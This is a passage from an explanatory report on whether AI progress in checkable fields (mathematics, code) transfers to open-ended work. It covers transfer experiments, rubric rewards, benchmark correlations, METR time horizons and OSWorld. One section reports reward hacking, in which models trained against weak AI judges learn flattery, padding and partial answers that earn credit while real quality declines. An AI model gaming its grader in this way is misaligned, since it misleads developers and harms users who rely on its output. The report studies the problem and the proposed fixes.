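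Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on another field, but they improved substantially at logic, simulation and table tasks only when trained on the field being tested. Within mathematics and code, training on other fields raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones. These results may slightly overstate transfer between fields, because the researchers picked the version of each model that did best on average across the tests.

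Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning brings out ability the models already have. If so, a breakthrough in mathematics would be a better sign of progress in fields with a large written record, such as published law, than of progress in work that leaves little public text, such as running a particular company. The experiment didn't test this directly, since nobody measured how much text from each field the pretraining data contained.

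Training on harder mathematics can also make a model worse at other things. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on difficult problems instead of problems of mixed difficulty, it scored higher on a competition exam (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on a simple programming test (73.1% versus 82.3%).

Their comparison of finished models shows that a mathematics score can be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the competition exam, compared with 34.9% for a model trained on all six fields. On one kind of logic puzzle, however, it scored 0.5%, compared with 45.2% for the six-field model. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, but only the six-field model's training included such puzzles.

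Results were more negative for professional subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models with the versions they had started from. Models trained on mathematics or code gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on a group of mostly legal, financial and medical tests. In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on 40,000 mathematics problems raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered scores in the other fields by 1.8. In a different model, with 3 billion parameters, scores in the other fields rose by 1.4 points.

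This is good evidence that practice in mathematics doesn't supply legal or medical facts. It is weaker evidence about professional judgment, because these tests also have answer keys and depend heavily on knowledge. Some scores are also suspiciously low. One finance-trained model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on a medical test with three possible answers, where guessing would get about a third right. Both versions were probably failing to give answers the scoring program could read.

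### Advice and writing

Two experiments from 2026 tested models on tasks without an answer key, and their results appear to disagree. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 mathematics problems, using a checker to grade its answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 everyday requests, using a *reward model*, an AI model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The open-ended test was AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model and the score is adjusted for answer length.

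*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) started from a model of the same size that had already learned to reason and answer requests. Its open-ended test was WritingBench, also scored by an AI judge.

| Starting model | Added training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 (AlpacaEval) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
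| Qwen3-4B-Base | everyday requests | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 43.2 | 29.6 | 82.4 (WritingBench) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | mathematics | 66.8 | 34.7 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | code | 59.6 | 52.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | creative writing | 39.8 | 28.2 | 86.2 |

Training the base model on mathematics raised its AlpacaEval score by 45% as much as training it on everyday requests did. Training the experienced model on mathematics or code did not improve its writing, although training on code raised its mathematics score by 16 points. Its WritingBench score could still improve, since training on writing raised it by almost 4 points. That gain may be inflated, because Ding and colleagues used the same AI judge for training and testing, but this wouldn't explain why training on mathematics or code didn't help. They ran each experiment only once, so the one-point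 fall in the writing score after training on mathematics could be noise.

The most likely explanation for the differing results is that base models have a lot of room to improve at answering requests, and almost any reinforcement learning helps with this. A result from Ren and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on full mathematical reasoning and another on only the tidy final solutions. The second copy barely improved at competition mathematics, going from 14.7% to 17.0%, while the first reached 66.0%. Yet a reward model scored the second copy's answers to everyday requests higher, at 2.11 compared with 1.42 for the first copy and 0.53 before fine-tuning. The same happened with two other base models. The better answers seem to have come mainly from clearer writing rather than mathematical skill.

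Commercial models have already had a lot of training in answering requests, so they are closer to what Ding and colleagues started with. That study's null result is therefore probably the better guide to whether further improvement at mathematics will improve commercial models' writing.

Training on more checkable tasks may not help much either. Yin and colleagues also tested a model that other researchers had trained on about 230,000 checkable questions from many fields. It scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, hardly better than the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Mathematics training did better on Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended requests, where it produced 71% of the gain that training on everyday requests did. The size of the gaps depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the AlpacaEval gap between the two kinds of training shrank from 31 points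 to 13, although the order stayed the same.

Ding and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the model by comparing the 10% of its artificial neurons that were most active in each field. Of the neurons in this group for mathematics or question answering, 52% were in the group for both. The overlap between creative writing and any other field was 26–30%. This fits partial transfer, with less carried over to more distant tasks, but shared neurons alone don't show that training one skill will improve another.

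Reasoning at length, which RLVR encourages, can still help with open-ended work if developers reward it there. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on everyday requests using a reward model. The version that reasoned before answering scored 50.4 on a test of such requests, compared with 42.0 for one that answered directly. On creative writing, the two scored almost the same, at 84.3 and 83.6.

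### Work with computers and tools

AI *agents* do tasks by issuing commands and using tools, and transfer among these tasks looks fairly broad. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a command line would respond to an agent. The model's score on that task rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and it also got better at predicting responses in software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), web search (20.2 to 32.0) and the use of other tools (53.5 to 58.5). The gains appeared within the first 10 training steps. They may reflect general knowledge of how computers respond to actions, as the paper suggests, but gains this quick could also come from learning the format of the exercise. Predicting a response is also easier to score than completing a task.

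Two other studies tested agents on the tasks themselves. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training on about 10,300 records of software work raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success at command-line tasks from 47% to 50%, a small gain given a reported spread of 2 to 4 points in the starting scores. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports some improvement in environments that an 8-billion-parameter agent had never seen. Because a program can score all of this work, the results are evidence that practice transfers between measurable tasks, but they leave open whether an agent would also get better at deciding what a client needs.

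### Would larger models transfer more?

The evidence on model size is mixed. Ren and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same mathematics solutions. A 14-billion-parameter model's programming score rose by 17.6 points, while an 8-billion-parameter model's rose by only 1.9. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful habits, such as going back to correct a mistake. Null results from models with 1.5 billion parameters may therefore be weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

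Hu and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with gains in the trained field growing more than gains elsewhere as models got larger. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the pattern differed little between models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. All the models trained in these studies were far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so applying the results to those systems means extrapolating well beyond the data.

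Commercial developers also have no reason to train on mathematics alone. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six fields together worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone. If developers can find usable rewards for open-ended work, they can add that work to the mixture without waiting for skill in mathematics to transfer.

### Replacing the checker with a rubric

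A reward model gives one overall score, and it can be hard to know what the score rewards. A rubric breaks quality into separate points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method, which has five steps:

1. An expert or an AI model writes a list of points for each question, including faults to avoid, and gives each point a weight.
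2. An AI judge decides, point by point, whether each answer meets the description.
3. A program combines the decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.

The reward is

R = (weight of wanted points covered + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

Suppose a question about chest pain has a rubric with three items: tell the patient to call an ambulance (weight 5), list other warning signs (3), and avoid suggesting waiting until morning (2). An answer that mentions the ambulance, omits the other signs and doesn't suggest waiting scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Unlike a pass-or-fail checker, this partial credit lets the model learn even when none of its answers is fully correct.

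Rewards like these could shorten the lag considerably. Yin and colleagues trained their everyday-requests model in 3.3 hours on one machine with eight processors. It matched the mathematics-trained model at easier mathematics and did far better on AlpacaEval, where it already scored 34.8% with only 1,000 training requests. But the reward model had learned from a large collection of human preferences, and each request called for a single short reply. For work that takes weeks, people would first have to collect judgments of finished projects, which is much slower.

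### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the medical experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey in which a model learned to satisfy an incomplete rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading AI models then checked the points for which the trained model had newly received credit. The share of new medical credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

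Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, merely implied what was required, or gave a related idea in place of the right one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. Its training reward kept rising, so a forecaster relying on it would have missed the decline.

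After the medical model was trained with the strong judge, the three leading models chose its answers over the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but mostly chose the untrained model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.1 points on a seven-point scale), but less accurate (down 0.9) and much less concise (down 2.9).

Mahmoud and colleagues plausibly suggest that the cause was how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is correlational, and all the judges were AI models that could miss the same errors.

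*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar behaviour, listing flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that work on AI judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model has no fixed list to exploit. For writing, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a reward that recognises the work of expert writers. The need for such fixes suggests that writing a rubric isn't enough to make an open-ended field as measurable as mathematics.

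### Training a model to plan research

The most encouraging result for rubrics comes from writing research plans, a task close to research judgment. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used published papers to train a 30-billion-parameter model on this task. For each paper, an AI model extracted a research goal and a list of ten features that a good plan should have. The model in training saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the list, and gave credit for a feature only if that part of the plan met all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. This lets a model learn from a judge no more capable than itself, because the judge has information that the writer lacks.

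The researchers also strictly limited the length of the final plan, after early versions had grown much longer. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans, and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric items. In medicine and other sciences, where AI judges graded the plans, scores improved by 12–22% relative to the original model.

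This is stronger evidence of real improvement than a higher rubric score, because human experts made the comparison. The length limit and the guideline against flaws may explain why the outcome was better than in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The experts judged the plans without anyone carrying them out to see which produced better research. The goals also came from papers that had already succeeded, so the study didn't test whether the model could choose a worthwhile research question. Goel and colleagues did show that developers can improve planning directly. If developers do this on a large scale, planning could improve without an earlier jump in mathematics, and mathematics scores would then give little warning.

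## Benchmark scores compared across fields

Training experiments can show cause and effect, but so far only in fairly small models. Benchmark scores exist for hundreds of models, including the largest commercial ones, but the researchers who compare them did not control what those models trained on. Some researchers use the scores to test whether models that do well in one field also do well in others. Others convert scores from different fields into time horizons and estimate how far one field lags behind another.

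### A single scale for many tests

To look for a *general capability factor*, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. It accounts for most of the differences between models if those that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. For *K* tests that all correlate with one another at *r*, the share of the variation it explains is

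share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks, using a public leaderboard from July 2026. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, close to the 79% Zhu measured. Such a figure is mostly another way of stating the average correlation, rather than a separate discovery about the structure of AI ability.

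Other studies find similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores.

According to Zhu, Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few such components could predict a model's other scores, including its performance as an agent. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) goes further and gives each model a single score. Ho and colleagues developed the method in 2025 and put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on the same scale.

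A weighted sum needs a complete table, and few models have taken every test. Epoch AI therefore uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

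*Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI takes each model's best score on each benchmark, adjusts it so that random guessing scores zero, and fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The index assumes that a single dimension can describe ability, so a smooth rise in ECI is not evidence that ability is one-dimensional.

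The rest of the variation is harder to interpret. Krakauer's second component explains 7%, and has school arithmetic and short programming problems at one end and competition mathematics and graduate-level science at the other. It can't separate measurable work from open-ended work, because all five benchmarks have answers that a program can mark.

Zhu's data included four "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work. Two test conversational agents, one tests work at a command line, and one, GDPval, rates models on professional tasks. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. They formed a separate group only when Zhu extracted three factors, and the standard statistical test supported only one factor. Earlier studies had settled on three or eight factors, depending partly on their rule for when to stop adding factors. The correlation between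 the economic and academic benchmarks seems to support the general-ability explanation, but much of it may come from scores on both rising over time.

### Why rising scores correlate

Suppose that the best mathematics score and the best legal score both rise over five years, as follows.

| Year | Mathematics score | Change | Legal score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | | 10 | |
| 1 | 32 | +12 | 16 | +6 |
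| 2 | 36 | +4 | 22 | +6 |
| 3 | 48 | +12 | 24 | +2 |
| 4 | 52 | +4 | 26 | +2 |
| 5 | 60 | +8 | 32 | +6 |

The mathematics and law scores have a correlation of 0.98, but their yearly changes have a correlation of exactly zero. The correlation between changes in mathematics and changes in law one year later is also zero. A forecaster who saw a 12-point jump in mathematics could predict the next change in law no better than one who knew only that both scores usually rise.

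Researchers testing for early warning have to compare changes in scores, or compare models of the same age. Comparing changes takes more data than anyone has. Three years of quarterly results give only 12 changes, and with 12 pairs a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 before a standard test can distinguish it from zero.

Zhu and Krakauer both took the other approach, subtracting from each score the part that release date predicts. The remainder measures how good a model is for its age. In Krakauer's data, this adjustment reduced the share of variation explained by one component from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Zhu used a slightly different measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33,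 so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, in both studies, models that were good for their age in one field were usually good for their age in others. The general-ability explanation predicts this pattern, which counts against the strictest form of the domain-specific explanation.

Zhu also ran a test closer to forecasting. He hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it.

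| Information used for the prediction | Share of variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
| Average score on the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors drawn from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

Other scores therefore predicted much better than the date did. The extra gain from three factors appeared only with linear prediction methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees, so it may not be robust. The larger gain over the date matters more here, but it has two weaknesses as evidence of early warning. First, the other 11 benchmarks included the three remaining economic ones, and Zhu didn't test predictions from academic scores alone. Second, he was predicting the scores of models that already existed. A model's high score in mathematics may help a lot in predicting its ability at paid work today, but help little in predicting what next year's models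 can do.

The correlation also has more than one possible cause. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that AI companies may work on every field before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. Scores would then rise together even if nothing carried over between fields. The companies with the most money would have the best models for their age in every field, so adjusting for release date wouldn't remove this effect. Alternatively, the scores may reflect a real underlying ability. As evidence of flexibility, Epoch AI notes that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained on.

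For fields that companies can train on, a forecaster may not need to know which cause explains the correlation. The cause is crucial for fields where companies can't easily make or buy a training signal, because if the correlation comes from separate work in each field, it could disappear there.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

If training on checkable tasks has made models more specialised, the general factor should have weakened since developers began training models to reason at length in late 2024. Krakauer reports that, on four benchmarks, the share of variation explained by one component fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% among those released in the next six months and 64% among later ones. But the last group contained only four models, so one unusual model could change the result, and Krakauer notes that the data can't confirm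 a second factor.

Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still had an average correlation of 0.79, so a collapse is unlikely. But the two studies used different benchmarks, and a sample that includes both weak and strong models will produce high correlations even if the strongest models have begun to specialise.

Some fields may also be better indicators than others. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used records of models' work in one field to predict their ability in another. Records of coding and security work predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as records from those fields did. Mathematics and science records predicted coding ability much less accurately than coding records did, with squared errors 18 and 11 times as large, respectively.

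A likely reason is that coding and security tasks require a model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, as well as to reason. Mathematics problems test these other skills less. If so, results on long tasks with many steps may be the most useful for predicting open-ended work, even though famous theorems get more attention.

### Which measures sped up

A sudden change in the rate of progress is more informative than a steady rise, because forecasters can check other fields for a similar change around the same date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a change in four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

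They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, used each to predict the later results, then added another observation and repeated the process. Their main measure was the error over the next six months, which penalises a complicated curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly.

Progress had sped up on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The curve that fitted these three best overall had one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them. Progress was two to three times as fast on the second line. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact shape is uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

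A program also scores WeirdML, so if measurability alone determined the pace of progress, WeirdML should have sped up with the other benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that it showed no speedup because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setting. If so, progress sped up in the kinds of work that developers trained on, and the gain did not fully carry over even to another coding test. This fits partial transfer better than general ability. The evidence is thin because WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and an acceleration would be hard to detect in so short a series.

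Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and companies have deliberately sought improvement. Work that is harder to verify, such as open-ended work, may not have sped up in the same way. ECI includes some writing, but a rise in the combined index doesn't show that writing improved.

### Time horizons in nine benchmarks

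Correlations don't measure how far apart two fields are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated that distance by applying the time-horizon formula to nine existing benchmarks.

METR used published benchmark results and ran no new tests. When results were available for tasks of different difficulty, it estimated both the horizon and β, the slope of the success curve. When only an overall score was available, it assumed β = 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that score. For example, suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 2 minutes, half take 8, and a model passes 50% overall. The estimated horizon is 4 minutes, because the formula then predicts success on 65% of the short tasks and 35% of the long ones, which averages 50%.

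| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The lag between software and computer use can be calculated from the ratio of their horizons and the doubling time. If the ratio is 50, computer use is log2(50) = 5.6 doublings behind, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. A ratio of 40 gives 21 months and a ratio of 100 gives 27. The lag depends more on the doubling time than on the exact ratio, since at seven months per doubling a ratio of 50 gives over three years.

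When two fields improve at different rates, the lag between them isn't fixed, as self-driving shows. The time horizon of Tesla's system was doubling about 0.6 times a year, while a field with a four-month doubling time doubles its horizon three times a year. The ratio between the two horizons therefore grows more than fivefold each year. METR estimated Tesla's horizon from owners' reports of how far cars travelled before a driver took over, but owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo, a rival company, was probably far ahead, so the estimate may reflect Tesla's progress more than the field's.

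Human time isn't always a useful unit. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under 2 minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline to 50% success would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this isn't a good measure of the model's ability, because a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments in it.

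The human times were also often rough. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For a programming benchmark, he relied on his memory of how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR says that each benchmark's result is noisy but that together the results point to a similar trend. A critic in Transformer, an online publication about AI, objects that the benchmarks share the same faults, including guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and heavy training by AI companies. If all nine estimates are biased in the same way, their agreement doesn't make them reliable.

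### Did computer use follow two years later?

METR's comparison included few fields with short time horizons, and METR said it didn't know whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. Later results from computer use, one such field, provide a test.

*OSWorld*, a benchmark from 2024, gives a model tasks on a Linux computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. A script checks whether the model completed each one. The median task took people about two minutes. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at launch completed 12%.

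The results below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results for a revised version of the test. All four models had a limit of 100 steps. The last column is only a rough conversion because it treats every task as two minutes long and uses METR's assumption that β = 0.6.

| Model | Date of result | Success | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% | 1 minute |
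| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% | 6 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% | 16 minutes |

The horizon rose from 1 minute to 16, or four doublings, in the about 17 months between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Fable 5's result. It therefore doubled about every 4.3 months, close to the rate METR assumed. The 16-minute horizon is shorter than expected, since a horizon of 2 minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would have reached about 38 minutes by August 2026.

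At scores this high, however, a benchmark of two-minute tasks is a poor measure of horizon. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found serious errors in about 10% of its tasks. If a model can't pass those tasks, the maximum score is about 90%, so a score of 86% is close to it. Near the maximum, small differences in score imply large differences in horizon.

A newer benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), avoids part of this problem. Its 108 jobs take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount on messy receipts, and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs. By early December, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 and had no results yet for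 several newer models.

By the same rough conversion, 20.6% implies a horizon of 20 minutes and 44.3% implies 74 minutes. A second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting scored 31.4%, or 39 minutes. On the older benchmark, Opus 5 scored 83.4%, which implies only 13 minutes, or about 37 if a tenth of the tasks are impossible to pass. The estimates for Opus 5 therefore range from 13 to 74 minutes.

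These figures put computer use 16 to 26 months behind software, so METR's estimate of about two years has held up fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a software horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. At four months per doubling, the best software horizon would have been 13 minutes in mid-2024 and 74 minutes around the end of March 2025. The lag runs from those two dates to August 2026, by which time Opus 5 had reached its computer-use horizon.

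That success is weaker evidence of early warning than it may seem. METR expected computer use to improve because it was already improving at a similar rate. A forecaster who extended the computer-use trend without seeing any software scores would have made the same prediction. Showing that software results add information would require progress in computer use to speed up or slow down some time after progress in software did, and the data are too sparse to check this.

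Some of the improvement may also be coding ability measured a second time. Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of the original OSWorld tasks entirely by typing commands, and could replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30%. A model that got better at coding would score higher even if it was no better at using a mouse. The scores are also hard to compare over time, because the benchmark's makers rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025 and have kept changing them.

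The failures on *OSWorld 2.0* are perhaps more informative about open-ended work than the scores. Agents mostly handled individual actions well but lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their work. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their errors. Some jobs that people found easy were hard for the agents. Opus 5's best run satisfied 78% of the checkpoints on average but completed only 44% of the jobs, so the partial score greatly overstates its value to a client who needs finished work.

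### Estimating a lag from messiness

Many of these failures involve what Kwa and colleagues called messiness, such as changing conditions and missing information. They found that among tasks of the same length, success fell by about 8 percentage points with each additional messy feature. This drop can be converted into an approximate lag.

Near a 50% success rate, an 8-point fall lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.32. With β = 0.6, a doubling of the horizon raises the log-odds by 0.6, so each feature offsets a little over half a doubling, or about two months of progress at four months per doubling. By their ratings, writing a good research paper would have about 6 to 12 more of these features than the average task in their set. Writing one would therefore be 3 to 6 doublings harder than an average software task of the same length. That is a lag of about one to two years at four months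 per doubling, or two to four years at seven months.

This estimate extends the trend well beyond the messiest tasks in the set. Messiness also explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained (R² = 0.25), so two equally messy tasks could have very different lags. The online essay *The length of horizons* makes the related objection that the tasks were not messy enough to show how benchmarks differ from real work.

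Any such estimate is possible only because Kwa and colleagues also found that success had risen at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the task set. If success on messy tasks were rising more slowly, the lag would keep growing, as it does for Tesla's cars.

### How much the statistical criticisms matter

Critics raised several problems with time horizons in late 2025 and 2026, some of which affect a single model's horizon much more than the overall trend. For example, *How to game the METR plot* discusses Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If horizons double every four months, a lag calculated from this model alone could be wrong by about six months if the true horizon is at the bottom of the interval, or about eight months if it is at the top.

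METR has also corrected its own figures. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the analysis lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress. But METR warns that results are becoming more sensitive to modelling assumptions as models succeed at nearly all the available tasks.

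METR's 80% horizon is less reliable than its 50% horizon. In a separate note, METR explains that its formula has too few parameters to fit the two independently, so improvement on very hard tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon. This affects estimates of the lag between occasional success and the dependable work that each part of a real job may require.

Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's formula with more flexible curves. The flexible curves were better at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures they used. They changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range in which longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Horizons on computer-use tasks passed through much of this range in 2025 and 2026. If longer computer-use tasks in this range are also hardly any harder, which nobody has shown, part of the fast growth in these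 horizons reflects only a small improvement in ability.

They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of software ability even where "hours of human work" is a poor description. Their analysis still showed exponential growth. The horizon formula doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build this trend into the results.

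A bigger difficulty is that human time often predicts success poorly outside software. If a model's log-odds of success rise by Δ, its horizon grows by Δ/β doublings, where β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. With β = 0.6, a rise of 0.6 doubles the horizon. With β = 0.15, the same rise multiplies it by 16. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of work tasks across the labour market, illustrates this with success curves of different slopes. Two fields can therefore make the same progress in success rates but show very different growth in time horizons. For this reason, METR left out benchmarks where β was usually below 0.25, which makes its comparison more reliable but also excludes fields where time horizons work badly as a measure.

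Forecasts are less reliable than descriptions of the past. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data. They fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A lag of 5.6 doublings is 22 months if each doubling takes four months, but 17 months if doublings speed up to one every three months. The evidence supports a rapid rise in measured ability and a lag between software and computer use of roughly one and a half to two years, but applying that lag to other fields would require checking their growth rates first.

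### Nearly every field had a checker

METR's nine benchmarks cover several subjects, but almost all are scored automatically. The researchers note that benchmark tasks are "cheap to run and score, and therefore easy to improve on" with reinforcement learning. They expect real tasks to be harder, but don't know whether progress on them lags by a constant gap or is slower. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, involve skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

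The same limitation applies to *OSWorld 2.0*. AI judges contribute only 11.5% of its score, and programs determine the rest. Computer use had a long horizon gap in 2025, but developers could build practice environments for it and reward success automatically. The lag of about two years is therefore between two measurable fields, one of which took longer to become practical to train on.

Newer benchmarks come closer to professional work. On the tests listed on Snorkel AI's page, the best success rates in December 2026 were 46% in legal procedure, 31% in insurance underwriting, 25% in finance and 28% in manufacturing. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in law, while Muse Wonder led manufacturing by 8 points, as one would expect if a general factor leaves some real differences between the strongest models. But several of these tests also select work whose outcomes can be verified. They can measure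 whether an agent followed the right procedure and reached an acceptable decision on a case someone else had prepared, but they don't test the part of the job where a manager or lawyer decides what the problem is.

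## The same work graded by tests and by people

Software and computer use differ both in the work itself and in how easy it is to score, so a lag between them could come from either. Researchers can isolate the effect of scoring by grading the same AI outputs twice, once with a checker and once by *holistic grading*, in which a person judges whether the whole piece of work is usable. Software suits this design because the tests already exist and people make this kind of holistic judgment every day. In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change to the code, called a patch or *pull request*, and a maintainer either *merges* it into the project or asks for more work.

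### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared grading by tests with grading by people on 18 issues from two large open-source libraries. Human developers had taken 20 minutes to 4 hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the original developers' tests. Its code passed those tests in 38% of attempts (95% interval 19–57%). METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

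| Defect | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

To resolve one issue, Claude had to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. Its version passed the original tests, but it rewrote a routine the library already had and lacked adequate tests or documentation. The reviewers thought a person could fix it in 15 minutes. They estimated that the four patches that passed would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a person needs for the whole job.

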